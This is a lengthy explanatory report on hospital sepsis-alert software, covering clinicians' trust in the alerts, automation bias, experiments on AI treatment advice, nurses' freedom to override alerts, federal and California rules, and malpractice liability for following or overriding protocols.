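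Few of the physicians could explain how the new alert worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked results against fixed limits, as the old one had. This didn't seem to bother them. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, or because a colleague or head of department recommended it. Some wanted to know whether the patients in the validation studies resembled their own. They could also question the developers and ask for changes.

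After feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it sent an alert. This change probably mattered a good deal because a physician who went to the bedside could usually find something wrong, although the alerts gave somewhat less warning. If software flags a patient who still looks well, a physician has little to check the alert against and may reasonably conclude that it is mistaken.

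Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse at one hospital, and all six ignored the score from Epic's sepsis module. They complained that it was late, often wrong and hard to interpret, and that it didn't help them decide what to do next. One emergency physician said that a department that relied on it would run three or four hours behind its own clinicians.

Hospital policy nevertheless required staff to respond to the alert. They could reply that treatment had already started, reply that they had notified the physician, or silence the alert briefly. An audit log from this hospital might therefore show excellent compliance by staff who paid no attention to the score, because a response rate measures only whether clinicians answered the alert, not whether it influenced them.

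Zhang and colleagues argue that the module's deeper problem is that it competes with physicians. It offers a view on the final diagnosis, which physicians regard as their own job, when they would rather have help deciding which tests to order. The TREWS interviews make this less convincing as a general explanation. TREWS also asked clinicians to confirm or reject a diagnosis of sepsis, yet they described it as a "second pair of eyes" rather than a competitor. Timing and accuracy seem more likely reasons for the difference, and TREWS also benefited from replacing something everyone disliked.

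Both sets of interviews are small, and the hospitals may not be typical. Zhang and colleagues recruited their participants through personal contacts. Some of the TREWS researchers were affiliated with Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system.

### Advice about treatment

A sepsis alert is a diagnostic claim that later tests can support or undermine. Treatment advice is harder to check, because nobody knows the best dose of fluid for a particular patient or what would have happened under a different dose. Most experiments on treatment advice for sepsis use or imitate the AI Clinician, a model trained on records of past intensive-care patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups according to their condition. For each group, it recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs it estimates would lead to the fewest deaths.

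In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive-care clinicians four real cases each and asked them to think aloud. The participants saw a model's advice for three of the cases, once as plain text and twice with a chart that explained it. The researchers chose cases in which the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

Seven participants never let the advice affect a decision. Two accepted at least part of it every time, and three either took it whole or ignored it, depending on how sure they felt. The other twelve did something the researchers had not expected, which they call negotiating. These clinicians might accept the fluid but refuse the blood-pressure drug, change a dose, or agree with the plan but postpone half of it. One would have started with fluids and added the drug a couple of hours later if the patient hadn't responded.

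Participants chose exactly what the model recommended in about 42% of cases when they could see its advice and 33% when they couldn't. The advice therefore changed few decisions completely, though it changed parts of others. A hospital that records only "accepted" or "overridden" would miss most of this partial influence. For example, it would count a physician who gave the recommended blood-pressure drug but less fluid than recommended as having overridden the model.

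Clinicians often had specific reasons for refusing recommendations. The model sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her." Eight participants expected the advice to match the guidelines and grew suspicious when it didn't. Seniority didn't predict who would follow the advice, and the two clinicians who always accepted some of it were both attending physicians.

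*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how advice affected doses. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and a blood-pressure drug in 16 computer-based cases. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's recommendation, or that recommendation with a list of the data that had influenced it most.

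| What the doctor saw | Average difference in fluid dose from doctors without advice |
|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 mL an hour |
| AI recommendation | 90 mL an hour |
| AI recommendation with an explanation | 85 mL an hour |

Only the two AI results were statistically significant. They don't show that doctors trust software more than each other, because 70 is not far from 90 and the other doctors' doses already differed from the AI's. Adding an explanation made almost no difference, which is a clearer result.

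The doctors' opinions of the advice poorly predicted how they used it. Afterwards, they rated their likelihood of using such a system between 2 and 3 out of 5 on average, yet its recommendations had influenced their prescriptions. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed the explained advice no more closely than those who didn't. This mismatch is a reason for caution about Zhang and colleagues' own prototype, which forecasts a patient's risk of sepsis and recommends tests to reduce the uncertainty. The same six clinicians tried it for about half an hour each and liked it very much, and one promised to order whatever tests it needed. Nobody has shown that they would order the recommended tests, or that doing so would improve their diagnoses.

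### Dismissing good advice and obeying bad advice

Physicians can err by dismissing a correct recommendation or by following a wrong one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, leads to the second mistake.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, studied how 38 intensive-care physicians responded to treatment advice in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis and received advice that seemed to come from an AI, although the researchers had written it. For two of the six patients, the recommended dose was an extreme overdose or underdose.

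After prescribing, the physicians had to say whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the AI's recommendation. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. The conditions made these good results easier to achieve, because the unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the briefing had warned that the system was untested on live patients.

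A third of the recommendations were also unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If only 2% were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. About 94% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe, and a manager reading those figures might well conclude that physicians were too stubborn.

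If the hospital urges physicians to trust the system more, they might stop only 15% of safe recommendations, but they would probably let more unsafe ones through as well. If they caught 65% of the unsafe ones, they would stop 137 fewer safe recommendations and let through seven unsafe ones instead of three. The 15% and 65% are invented, but the trade-off is real, because general encouragement to accept advice doesn't help physicians tell good advice from bad. Warning them about automation bias doesn't help them do so either, and would probably lead them to reject more of both. Whether four more unsafe doses are acceptable depends on how much harm they do and on whether the rejected safe doses were any better than what the physicians chose themselves.

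In other tasks, clinicians have been much worse at catching errors. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Automation bias is probably most dangerous where the user most needs advice. An intensive-care specialist can recognise an absurd dose without help, but a general practitioner who is unsure about a rash has less knowledge with which to judge the software's answer.

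The best evidence on diagnosis comes from a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states, led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, a model that was biased in more than about one case in five would reduce accuracy overall.

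The patients in Jabbour's study had breathing failure, and sepsis was not among the diagnoses. Festor's experiment concerned doses for patients already known to have sepsis. Neither tested how a false sepsis alert affects a physician who is still deciding whether a patient has sepsis. The pneumonia cases come closest, and they suggest that such an alert would mislead some physicians.

Newer systems have not clearly solved the problem. In a review from August 2026, Taj and colleagues found only one eligible trial of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a diagnostic aid. The model did not improve the reasoning of the 50 physicians in the trial. Current models are much more capable, so they might help more. They might also be harder to disagree with, because a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis is more persuasive than a score.

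### Do explanations help?

Clinicians often ask for explanations. Hospital staff in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* wanted to know how a sepsis model was built and what went into its predictions before they used it. Kathleen Blake, an adviser at the American Medical Association, told Smith that clinicians had come to trust TREWS's alerts. She cited the researchers' suggestion that clinicians adopted the system because it showed them what had triggered each alert.

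Clinicians who used TREWS at the Maryland-area community hospital told Henry and colleagues that understanding the calculation for a particular patient wouldn't change their decision, and that they had little time to explore it. Epic's module displayed the factors behind its score, but the list was buried so deep in the software that only one of Zhang's six participants knew about it.

Explaining an AI's recommendations has done little to improve clinicians' decisions in experiments. In Jabbour's study, clinicians who saw the biased model's explanations were still 9.1 points less accurate than they had been without AI. They were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation, but that gap could easily be due to chance. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said the difficulty is that clinicians must understand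 both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Sivaraman and colleagues found that explaining the model's advice with a chart of the most influential data, rather than giving it in plain text, raised clinicians' ratings of its usefulness by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale and of its effect on their confidence by 1.1. However, their decisions agreed with the model no more often. Raising confidence without improving judgement is undesirable, and could be dangerous when the model is wrong.

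An explanation might still help if it gave the physician something to check. A physician who reads "Lactate has doubled since 6 a.m." can check the record, and may know that the patient had a seizure at 5:30, which could explain the rise. The physician can't check a chart of weights in this way. The experiments here mostly tested explanations like the chart, so they don't rule out a benefit from simpler ones.

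### Fewer alerts, feedback and trusted colleagues

The obvious way to reduce alert fatigue is to send fewer alerts. Silencing alerts for patients already under treatment has little downside, but raising the alert threshold means missing more sepsis. Field comparisons of systems that alert more and less often suggest that clinicians respond to a larger share of alerts when they are rare, though none isolates the effect of volume.

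Feedback on past alerts is promising but largely untested. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms were apparent, some suggested trial evidence, and others said they would need to dismiss an alert themselves and later learn that the patient had sepsis. A hospital could tell physicians what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed. It should also tell them about correct dismissals and about patients they treated who turned out not to have sepsis, because physicians who hear only about missed cases will learn to accept more alerts, including false ones.

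Colleagues influence physicians more in some circumstances than in others. A respected colleague's recommendation helped clinicians start using TREWS. Bedside pressure had much less effect in the simulated ward, where the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change each physician's mind about an unsafe recommendation. The nurse persuaded 2 of the 38 physicians (5%), both junior, who had been about to stop the unsafe recommendation but then let it through. A real nurse whom the physician had known for years might be more persuasive, whether the nurse was right or wrong.

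Junior physicians in that experiment had a better defence because they asked for help more often. They wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians, and unsafe advice made these requests more common. Asking for help only protects patients if someone senior is available, so a hospital that relies on junior staff at night can't count on it.

The remedy clinicians mention most often is examining the patient. Eleven of the 24 participants in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of whether blood flow improves when someone raises the patient's legs. Unlike an explanation, an examination supplies evidence the software didn't have, so it can expose a false alert or confirm a correct one that the physician was inclined to dismiss.

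However, physicians don't always recheck the evidence when they should. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of their participants and found that they looked longer at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but paid no more attention to its explanations, the patient's monitor or the chart than when the advice was safe.

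## How much freedom clinicians keep

Examining the patient can correct a wrong alert only if the clinician is free to act on the findings. This requires both the formal authority to decide and the practical freedom to use it. Practical freedom depends on how much time and explanation it takes to decline the protocol, and on whether declining affects the clinician's ratings or leads to discipline. A hospital can leave a clinician's authority intact and still remove most of the practical freedom, for example by requiring a ten-minute phone call for every refusal on a ward where staff are too busy to make one.

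A hospital can check its own design with four questions:

1. Can the clinician see the grounds for the alert?
2. Can the clinician decline at once, without waiting for someone else?
3. Can the clinician decline without penalty when the reasoning is sound, even if the patient turns out to have sepsis?
4. Can clinicians get the rule changed if it keeps giving the wrong answer?

Penalties are the hardest part to get right, because even careful clinicians are sometimes wrong. Suppose a nurse examines flagged patients and declines the protocol only when the chance of sepsis is about 5%. After 20 such decisions, there is a 64% chance that at least one of those patients had sepsis. If the hospital punishes nurses whenever a declined alert proves correct, even a careful nurse will probably be punished eventually, and the safest choice for nurses is never to decline. But a hospital that never reviews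 refusals also protects careless nurses. It has to judge each refusal by what the nurse knew and did at the time, regardless of what happened to the patient afterwards.

### Melissa Beebe's patient

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal about an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she was sure the alert was wrong because it didn't account for the patient's leukaemia. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although she knew this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative.

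UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the newspaper that protocols such as drawing blood after a sepsis alert are recommended but not required. It said a nurse who feels strongly that the protocol doesn't suit a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. The hospital said it doesn't discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless the decision is "blatantly against standards of care."

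Both accounts could be honest. A protocol may be "recommended" in the written policy while the people running the shift treat it as an order, and a nurse who believes she could lose her job for refusing will treat it as one too. Hospitals could easily fix this part of the problem by stating in the alert that nurses may decline the protocol after examining the patient, and whom to call if they do.

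The negative result doesn't prove that Beebe was right. No single test can rule out sepsis, and some leukaemia patients need antibiotics urgently even when they don't have it. Drawing blood is one of the mildest things a protocol can require, and a hospital could reasonably want it for many patients who turn out to be fine. Beebe's complaint about how the hospital presented the decision is stronger. "When an algorithm says, 'Your patient looks septic,' I can't know why," she said. Without the reason, she couldn't check whether the software had mistaken the effects of leukaemia for signs of sepsis.

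Other nurses reported similar constraints in a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses. Of those surveyed, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Within that group, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. About 16% of all respondents had therefore been prompted to make such choices and couldn't override the algorithm on their own. This figure may be too high for nurses in general, because the union campaigns on this issue and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

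### Physicians whose scores depend on the bundle

A physician can usually decline the sepsis bundle, but the decision may count against them later. SEP-1 scores the hospital as a whole, so one failed case in 200 makes little difference. But if the hospital breaks the results down by physician, one failure lowers the annual score of a physician with ten scored cases by ten percentage points.

Chance accounts for much of a physician's yearly score. At the 77% pass rate calculated earlier, a physician with ten cases a year could easily score 60% one year and 90% the next without practising differently. If the hospital shows the scores to colleagues or ties them to a bonus, the physician has a reason to order steps that a patient doesn't need.

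| Question | Nurse, by Beebe's account | Nurse, by UC Davis's account | Physician with an individual SEP-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the grounds? | No | Not addressed | The scoring rules are public; the alert's reasons depend on the software |
| Decline at once? | No, a physician must approve | Yes, but the nurse should contact the physician | Yes |
| Decline without penalty? | She feared discipline if wrong | Yes, unless blatantly against standards of care | For fluids, yes, with a written reason; late antibiotics lower the score |
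| Change the rule? | Her union could ask for talks on new technology | Not addressed | The hospital's protocol, perhaps; SEP-1 only through Medicare |

Nurses need written authority to pause the protocol while they call someone. Physicians already have that authority, so hospitals should instead avoid scoring individual physicians on a few cases, or have colleagues review the charts marked as failures before anyone draws conclusions from them.

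### The case for standard treatment

In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition of hospitals, physicians, health plans and life-science companies opposed a bill to protect clinicians who override software. The coalition argued that an unreviewed right to override could harm patients and let staff decide subjectively whether to use potentially life-saving information.

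Physicians who read the same written cases disagreed widely about which patients had sepsis, which gives some support to the concern about subjective decisions. If two similar patients are treated differently only because different physicians were on duty, at least one may well have received the worse treatment.

Supporters of standard treatment can also argue that clinicians have autonomy because their judgement usually helps patients. On this view, if a rule reliably saved more lives, clinicians ought to follow it even if they disliked it.

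That principle is hard to reject, but it also requires evidence that the rule does better than the clinicians it overrules, and no trial has compared mandatory and optional responses to the same sepsis alert. Uniform treatment can also be inaccurate. If 13% of alerts are correct and staff start the bundle after every one, they will start it for patients who don't have sepsis 87% of the time.

### The case for discretion

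Bedside staff argue that they have information the software lacks. "We have five senses, and computers only get input," Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser intensive-care nurse, told Scientific American. Beebe said she can become uneasy about a patient because of how their skin looks or feels.

A model called CONCERN provides evidence that nurses' impressions are informative. It was developed at Columbia University and uses the frequency and type of nurses' checks on a patient, along with notes such as "seems off". Becker's Hospital Review reports that in early results it warned of deterioration 5 to 26 hours before traditional methods. In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the nurse researcher Kelly Gleason described a randomised trial in which the model significantly reduced deaths and sepsis. It can only work if nurses notice something and change their behaviour before the usual measurements give a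 clear warning.

CONCERN's results support discretion to treat a patient whom the software hasn't flagged more than discretion to ignore a flag. They show that a nurse's worry is a useful sign of danger, but not that a nurse who feels no worry can safely dismiss an alert.

Another argument for clinical autonomy is fairness. If a nurse has to give two litres of fluid and the patient's lungs fill, responsibility can fall on the nurse for giving it. The hospital coalition wrote in its own letter that health care professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility" for care. If they do, they need enough control to refuse a treatment they believe is dangerous. A hospital that wants to keep that control for itself should name the physician or committee that ordered the treatment, so that responsibility doesn't fall on whoever was at the bedside.

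### Moral distress and loss of skill

Clinicians feel moral distress when they believe they know the right thing to do but something prevents them from doing it. Beebe used the term to describe following protocols against her judgement. Distress doesn't prove that a clinician was right, since clinicians can also feel it when a protocol stops them from making a mistake. But if many nurses report it about the same step, the hospital should check whether that step is causing harm.

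Other clinicians may feel no distress because they have stopped forming their own view. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Clinicians also warned the newspaper that penalising overrides would make staff rely more on the software. These are impressions, and nobody in the article measured skill. A nurse who defers to an alert might still be able to recognise sepsis without one.

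Loss of skill would matter most for patients whom the alert misses, because they depend entirely on staff noticing that something is wrong. In the earlier calculation for 1,000 admissions at Michigan, Epic's second model missed 28 of the 70 patients with sepsis. Even CONCERN would work less well if nurses began checking patients only after an alert, because it relies on their independent attention. A hospital could reduce the risk of skill loss by having trainees record their own assessment before they see the score.

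### Protocols that give junior staff more authority

Protocols can also increase freedom, particularly for clinicians with little authority. A standing order lets a nurse take blood cultures or order a lactate test without waiting for a physician. It can also make it easier for a new nurse to disagree with a senior physician, because the nurse can point to a rule the hospital has already approved.

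A protocol gives nurses more freedom if it permits them to start antibiotics when they previously could not, but it removes the option of waiting if it requires them to start. In Adam Hart's case, the protocol gave the charge nurse grounds to press for immediate treatment and left Hart to refuse on his own.

Software can leave nurses more freedom if its warnings lead them to investigate. Patricia Dykes, a research director at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, told the Wall Street Journal that AI used as an early warning system can increase nurses' autonomy. She said that warnings from CONCERN, the system the hospital uses, prompt nurses to work out what is happening.

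Nurses have also written such rules. In University of California Health's *Writing new history*, an emergency nurse with 25 years' experience remembers nurses drawing up paper decision trees for sepsis. People who help write a protocol are more likely to know why each step is there and whom to ask when one needs changing.

### Federal rules on seeing the grounds

Federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and part of the test is whether clinicians can review the software's reasoning. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

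- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart tracing.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

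To let clinicians review the software's advice independently, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the data it uses and describe in plain language how developers built and tested the algorithm. The FDA also recommends that the software show relevant information about the patient and note any missing data.

A sepsis alert that calls for urgent action will probably fail the review test, however well its reasoning is explained, because the FDA thinks a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to check that reasoning. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary data, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA's guidance also includes a warning that urgency increases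 automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert prompted them.

The FDA has taken this approach for several years. Its earlier guidance listed software that predicts sepsis among the products it should regulate, TechTarget reported. The 2026 revision moved the limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth but kept the general approach, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The revision still doesn't define "time critical", so a company might argue that an alert prompting a nurse to reassess a patient within a few hours falls outside the limit.

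The FDA's test determines whether software is a medical device. It doesn't give nurses the right to decline an alert, and a hospital can still attach a mandatory protocol to software the agency has cleared. The agency's reasoning is still useful to hospitals, because a shorter deadline for acting on an alert leaves clinicians less time to check whether the alert is wrong.

Another federal rule, HTI-1, requires developers of certified record systems to describe their predictive tools to users. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the description must be in plain language and cover the tool's intended use, the uses it isn't suited to, and the data its developers trained and tested it on. Users must be able to see it on the screen, by opening further details or by following a link.

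This requirement may not last. HTI-5, a proposal from the federal health technology office (ONC), would remove what the office calls AI "model card" requirements (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It still listed HTI-5 as a proposal in late August 2026. In a February letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

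The office has a point about usefulness at the bedside. Only one of the six interviewed users of Epic's sepsis module knew where to find the factors behind the score. A model card would help Beebe even less, because it describes the software in general and doesn't show why a particular patient triggered an alert. The card is more useful to the committee choosing a detector, which needs to know whether the developers tested the detector on patients like the hospital's.

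### Laws on declining without penalty

California considered two bills to help clinicians who disagree with software, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of them, AB 1979, on September 30, 2026. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) confirms that it is now law. It requires health care providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when decision-support software informs a patient's care. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026).

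The July version of the bill defined decision support to include statistical tools that produce a score to inform decisions about care, a definition broad enough to cover most sepsis models. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that the bill also barred facilities from using AI to perform licensed clinical functions independently, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. The regulator responsible for each facility or professional would enforce the bill.

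It is unclear whether AB 1979 would have helped Beebe. A nurse could argue that she can't exercise independent judgement if she needs a physician's permission and fears discipline. A hospital could reply that calling the physician is a reasonable way to settle the matter, particularly if the treatment is outside the nurse's authority. The duty to take "reasonable steps" could support either argument, and regulators haven't yet had to choose between them.

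Newsom vetoed AB 2575. According to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), the final version would have declared that workers providing direct patient care are free to use their professional judgement within their scope of practice, and it would have banned employers from retaliating against them. Workers could have complained to the state Labor Commissioner. A separate provision covered who is liable when nobody overrides a harmful recommendation.

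Earlier versions of the bill would also have let staff request a summary of how each system produces its results, but the final version left this out. The bill nearly failed on August 28, when 18 senators voted for it, 10 voted against it and 12 didn't vote, leaving it short of a majority of the 40-member Senate. The Senate then agreed to reconsider it, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026).

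National Nurses United supported the bill because it would protect workers who override unsafe AI recommendations from retaliation. The hospital coalition objected that employers could face liability for using peer review or discipline over a clinician's error. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise.

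Newsom makes a fair point about who should judge, but it doesn't justify leaving clinicians unprotected. A labour official may struggle to decide whether withholding fluid from a dialysis patient was reasonable. A panel of nurses and physicians could decide this much more easily, and a hospital can create one without a new law. The hospital could promise not to discipline anyone whose refusal the panel considers reasonable, and still allow action against someone who dismissed alerts without seeing the patients.

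The unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The president of the California Labor Federation said there was still work to do on regulating AI in health care.

Proposals elsewhere are at an earlier stage. The *Right to Override Act*, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, would set rules for hospital policies on overriding AI and protect clinicians from adverse employment actions. It went to the Senate health committee. *HB4804*, a bill introduced in Illinois, would put AI decision support for nursing under the control of a registered nurse.

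### Getting the rule changed

A federal nondiscrimination rule gives clinicians one way to challenge a tool that works badly for some patients. The 2024 rule, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use decision-support tools (The Salus Group, *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*). It also covers flowcharts used for triage (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*), so it could apply to a paper sepsis protocol.

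A federal court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced on June 1 that the core protections remain in effect. If nurses notice that an alert misses more septic patients of one race than another, they can therefore argue that the hospital has a legal duty to address the problem. The rule wouldn't help a nurse who simply thinks an alert is wrong about one patient.

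Union contracts can cover a wider range of objections. Beebe, who is also a union representative, used hers to request a formal discussion with hospital leaders before UC Davis introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. She and other nurses asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to its alerts. She told Scientific American that the leaders had few clear answers.

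UC Davis went ahead with a pilot, which shows that the contract gave nurses a right to be heard but not to block the device. The hospital stopped using it after about a year. Beebe said that nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the sensor detected them. The hospital said only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring.

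## The standard of care and liability for following or overriding

A clinician who declines a sepsis alert can face a lawsuit if the patient turns out to have sepsis. One who follows the protocol can face a lawsuit if the treatment injures the patient. The usual claim in both cases is negligence, and the patient or family has to prove four things:

- Duty: the clinician was responsible for the patient's care.
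- Breach: the care fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the same circumstances.
- Causation: the patient would have avoided the injury if the clinician had met the standard.
- Damage: the patient suffered a loss that a court can compensate.

A malpractice plaintiff must show that each element of the claim is more likely than not. A clinician can get the diagnosis wrong without breaching the standard of care. Relias Media describes an emergency physician who won a missed-sepsis case by showing careful consideration of every likely cause of the symptoms, and that a normal white blood cell count gave no reason to order blood cultures.

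Two invented cases illustrate the four steps. In the first, a physician dismisses an alert at 9 p.m. without seeing the patient, who gets antibiotics at 5 a.m. and dies. In the second, a nurse gives a dialysis patient 2.1 litres of fluid because the protocol requires it, and the patient spends three days on a ventilator.

| Step | Death after an override | Injury after following the protocol |
|---|---|---|
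| Duty | Clear, if the physician was responsible for the patient | Clear for the nurse, and for any physician who ordered the fluid |
| Breach | Likely, because a reasonable physician would probably have examined the patient or sent someone who could | Disputed; the protocol helps the defence, but the dialysis catheter was a visible reason to stop and ask |
| Causation | Hard to prove, because the patient might have died anyway | Easier, because the lungs filled soon after the fluid, though sepsis can also damage the lungs |
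| Damage | Death | Three days on a ventilator, and any lasting harm |

In the first case, the family's main difficulty is proving causation. Suppose 20% of similar patients die when antibiotics come late and 15% die when they come promptly. Of every 20 who die after a delay, five would have lived with prompt treatment, so there is a 25% chance that the delay killed this patient. That chance would exceed 50% only if prompt treatment cut the death rate by more than half. The reductions reported for SCREEN and TREWS were 15% and 18.7%.

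Those figures are averages over many kinds of patient, and an expert may be able to show that this patient was stable at 9 p.m. and had an infection that antibiotics reliably cure. Courts prefer that kind of evidence. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes English judges' reluctance to use population statistics to decide what caused one person's injury. Some American states soften the rule by letting families recover part of the damages for a lost chance of survival.

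A negligence claim requires an injury. A patient who gets one unnecessary dose of antibiotics usually has none, and any contribution to antibiotic resistance harms other people. But if a patient dies after a physician dismisses an alert, the family has an obvious grievance. Liability therefore puts more pressure on physicians to treat than to hold back, even when most alerts are false.

### How a protocol becomes evidence

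American juries usually learn what a reasonable clinician would have done from expert witnesses hired by each side. Plaintiffs' lawyers use published guidelines and SEP-1 to support their experts, and they can also use the hospital's own protocol. None of these determines the standard of care. SEP-1 is a particularly awkward guide because a patient's care can fail the measure over one missing comment about fluids.

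*Turner v. Faulkner County, Arkansas et al* (2021) concerned a woman in a county jail who died of sepsis from a ruptured appendix. A judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas had to decide how far her estate could rely on internal policies. He told the estate to identify any specific policy that it believed mirrored the standard of care. He would then consider letting the jury see the policy, with an instruction limiting how they could use it. His caution makes sense because if every internal rule automatically became the legal minimum, a hospital with stricter rules than the law requires would expose its staff to more lawsuits, and its lawyers might advise it to relax those rules.

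Following the protocol generally helps the defence. According to the defence lawyer quoted in *Here Are Common Allegations in Missed Sepsis ED Claims*, the ideal chart shows how the physician considered sepsis and used the hospital's pathway to choose a course of action. A chart with abnormal vital signs and no mention of sepsis is much harder to defend. Berz describes a similar approach in England, where a doctor who follows national guidance has strong evidence of reasonable care, and one who departs from it needs to explain why.

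A physician's liability for overriding an alert depends partly on how the protocol is worded. If the protocol requires staff to give 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram after every alert, a physician who gives less has broken a hospital rule, and a plaintiff's lawyer will tell the jury so. If it requires a clinician to examine the patient within 30 minutes and then choose the treatment, a physician who does so and gives less fluid has complied. Under the second version, a physician who dismisses the alert without seeing the patient is still rightly exposed to liability.

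States also differ in what a patient must prove. In some, a patient suing over emergency care has to show "willful and wanton negligence", which is much more serious than ordinary negligence. Legal Newsline reports that a widow whose husband died after doctors suspected sepsis lost at trial under that rule. She appealed, arguing that the jury should first have decided whether he had received emergency care at all, and lost again. An emergency physician who overrides an alert in such a state has considerably more legal protection than one who makes the same decision elsewhere.

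### Less weight on custom

Courts traditionally judged physicians by custom, or what other physicians normally do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, finished its first restatement of medical malpractice law, a summary that courts often follow but don't have to. Section 5 adopts a "reasonable physician" standard that custom informs but does not determine, according to UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1*. The restatement defines reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, as quoted in Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025). Juries may find that a customary practice does not meet this standard.

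The restatement's approach to custom could help either side in a sepsis alert case. If most physicians at a hospital click the alert away without reading it, a physician who did the same might have a defence under a strict custom rule, but a jury applying the restatement could decide that the whole department was careless. If most physicians give everyone the full fluid volume because of SEP-1, one who gave a dialysis patient less could point out that the guideline's advice on volume is conditional and rests on weak evidence.

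The change will be slow. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect states to adopt the restatement at different times and to different degrees. They warn physicians that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

### Court decisions

Few published decisions depend on a sepsis protocol, and no American court seems to have ruled on whether a clinician was negligent for overriding a sepsis alert. The nearest case is *Millerd v. United States*, which a federal court in Arkansas decided in May 2023. Grayson Millerd went to a veterans' hospital emergency room with fever, chills and a cough five days after doctors passed a tube into his airways to take a biopsy. A physician diagnosed bronchitis and sent him home with an antibiotic, according to Professional Negligence Law Reporter's *Failure to perform sepsis workup* (2024).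 Two days later he returned by ambulance, and surgeons found a flesh-destroying infection in his neck and chest.

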